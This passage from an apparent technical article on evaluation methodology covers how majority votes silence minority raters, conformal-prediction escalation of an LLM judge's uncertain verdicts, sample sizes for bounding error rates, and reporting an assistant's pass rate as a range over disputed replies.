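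With more voters, a majority vote can overrule the same people every time. In the audit of refusal labels, two annotators defined a refusal the same way and the third defined it differently, so the third was outvoted whenever the definitions conflicted. If the people outvoted are older staff who know which customers struggle with dates, the contract will consistently leave out what those customers need.

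Adding voters makes this worse. Suppose 20% of customers would object to a certain kind of reply, and the shop draws its raters at random from its customers. A single rater objects 20% of the time. The objectors win a vote of three people with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

and a vote of five about 6% of the time. A larger panel gives a more reliable picture of what most people think, and for the same reason a fainter trace of what the others think. A majority is therefore a sensible rule when the raters are trying to determine a fact and some of them slip. It is a poor one when a fault harms only a few customers.

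Keeping the individual votes avoids this. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend it for benchmarks, so that readers can tell a model's mistake from a verdict that a minority of physicians shares. When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches one and contradicts the other. If every HealthBench case had two physicians, a perfect judge could match at most about 89% of the individual verdicts (100% minus half of the 22.5% disagreement rate). That is well above the 77.5% of cases on which physicians agree, so human agreement is not an upper limit on a judge's score.

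A handful of votes, however, gives only a rough estimate of how many raters would accept a reply. Three passes out of five are compatible with a true share anywhere from 15% to 95%. A vote share also isn't the probability that a reply is good. If 60% of staff would accept a reply, the shop can't put 0.6 into the cost formula that compares false passes with false fails, because there may be no correct answer that the other 40% missed. In training, a developer could use the share as the reward, which gives a disputed response partial credit.

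An "undecided" verdict is easier to collect than many votes, since one rater can give it. But a rater may choose it because the billing record is missing, because both verdicts seem reasonable or because they are tired. Separate labels for "I need more information" and "either verdict is reasonable" would help, since the shop can look for the missing information. Any added label also creates another boundary to argue about, as a separate class for partial refusals does.

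None of these records determines whether the program should send the reply, so at run time someone has to choose a default or pass the reply to a person. Escalation works best when that person has the authority to set the standard. The shop's manager can decide that customers should always get a date, but a second physician reviewing a disputed case only adds another opinion. Once the manager has decided, the author can reword the clause so that the same kind of reply need not go to the manager again.

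### Escalating with a limit on errors

Sending every reply to a person would defeat the purpose of the contract, so the program has to predict which ones judges would disagree about, and this is difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement among physicians from features such as response length and the criterion's wording. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their model picked the disputed one 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

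The judge's own uncertainty is another possible signal. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used conformal prediction, which turns a judge's single score into a set of scores with a guaranteed chance of containing the human one. For the shop's pass/fail verdicts it could work like this:

1. Staff label 99 replies, and the judge gives a probability to each verdict on the same replies.
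2. For each reply, the program records how surprising the staff's verdict was, as 1 minus the probability the judge gave it.
3. For a guarantee of 90%, the program takes the 90th smallest of the 99 values. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new reply, the program keeps every verdict whose value is at most 0.7, which means every verdict to which the judge gives a probability of at least 0.3.

If the judge gives 95% to a pass and 5% to a fail, only the pass remains in the set of possible verdicts, and the program can act on it. If it gives 60% to a pass and 40% to a fail, both verdicts remain and the reply goes to staff. On average, the set contains the staff's verdict at least 90% of the time, as long as new replies come from the same source as the labelled ones.

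Gupta and Kumar built such sets for scores from 1 to 5 on news summaries. Across 1,918 scores, wider sets were associated with less reliable judgments (rank correlation 0.576). They also found that for between 33% and 67% of the documents, the judge contradicted itself at least once by ranking summary A above B, B above C, and C above A. This warning sign can be detected without human labels. Over all comparisons, the rate of such contradictions was only 0.8% to 4.1%, so an average would have hidden how many documents they affected.

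Even with the 90% guarantee, a program that automates verdicts can be wrong on more than 10% of the replies it handles alone. A set with both verdicts always contains the right one, so any errors fall among the other replies. If 400 of 1,000 replies get both verdicts, the guarantee still allows 100 errors among the remaining 600, and the program could be wrong on up to 17% of those.

A shop can test the error rate on those replies directly. Suppose it lets the judge decide alone whenever one verdict gets a probability of at least 0.95. Staff label a random sample of such replies without seeing the verdicts. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 replies would be

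0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If staff agree with all 59 verdicts, the shop can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With one error it would need 93 replies, and with two it would need 124. The shop must fix the cut-off before it collects these labels, because trying ten cut-offs on the same replies and keeping whichever passes would invalidate the 95% confidence. Since a false pass costs the shop eight times as much as a false fail, it should also test the passes separately.

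A judge that gives consistent verdicts may seem more certain than it is. Han and Kim ran their judges repeatedly and found almost no variation in the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had set to minimise randomness. GPT-6 Luna's verdicts on news summaries disagreed between runs at a rate of about 0.25. If the shop escalated replies based on variation between runs, staff would see almost none of the replies Haiku judged, however doubtful those replies were.

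Any guarantee of this kind is also relative to the labels that staff supplied. If those labels come from a majority vote, the guarantee limits how often the program's verdicts differ from the majority's, but not how often they differ from those of the people who were outvoted.

### Reporting a range

Suppose the shop tests an assistant on 100 requests. Staff agree that 70 replies pass and 20 fail, but they disagree about the other 10. The shop could report the results as follows.

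| Treatment of the ten disputed replies | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as fails | 70% |
| Give each half a point | 75% |
| Leave them out | 78% |
| Count them as passes | 80% |

Each figure is arithmetically correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell which rule the shop used. Reporting "between 70% and 80%, depending on ten disputed replies" gives the reader all the information. If we treat every HealthBench case as having two physicians, the same method turns the physicians' overall pass rate of 77% into a range of about 66% to 88%.

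This range differs from a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty from testing only a sample of possible requests. With 100 requests, sampling error widens the shop's range to about 61% to 88%. Testing 1,000 requests would narrow that to about 67% to 82%, but the ten points from disputed replies would remain, because the number of disputed replies grows with the number of requests.

The range also depends on the number of raters. If 80% of staff would accept a reply, two randomly chosen staff will disagree about it 32% of the time, and five will not all agree 67% of the time. A shop that uses two raters will therefore report a narrower range and look more certain than one that uses five, so the report should state how many people judged each reply.

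Two models with overlapping ranges aren't necessarily tied. Suppose a second assistant has 68 clear passes and four disputed replies, for a range of 68% to 72%. If all the disputed replies from both assistants give the 30-day rule instead of a date, the manager's decision applies to both. The first assistant wins 70 to 68 if those replies fail and 80 to 72 if they pass. But if the first assistant's disputes concern dates and the second's concern tone, the manager could fail the first assistant's disputed replies and pass the second's. The second assistant would then win 72 to 70.

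A range also shows which disputes are worth settling. If the shop requires a 65% pass rate before release, the first assistant passes however the manager judges the ten replies. If the shop requires 85%, the assistant fails either way. At 75%, the release depends on those ten replies, so the manager should read them.
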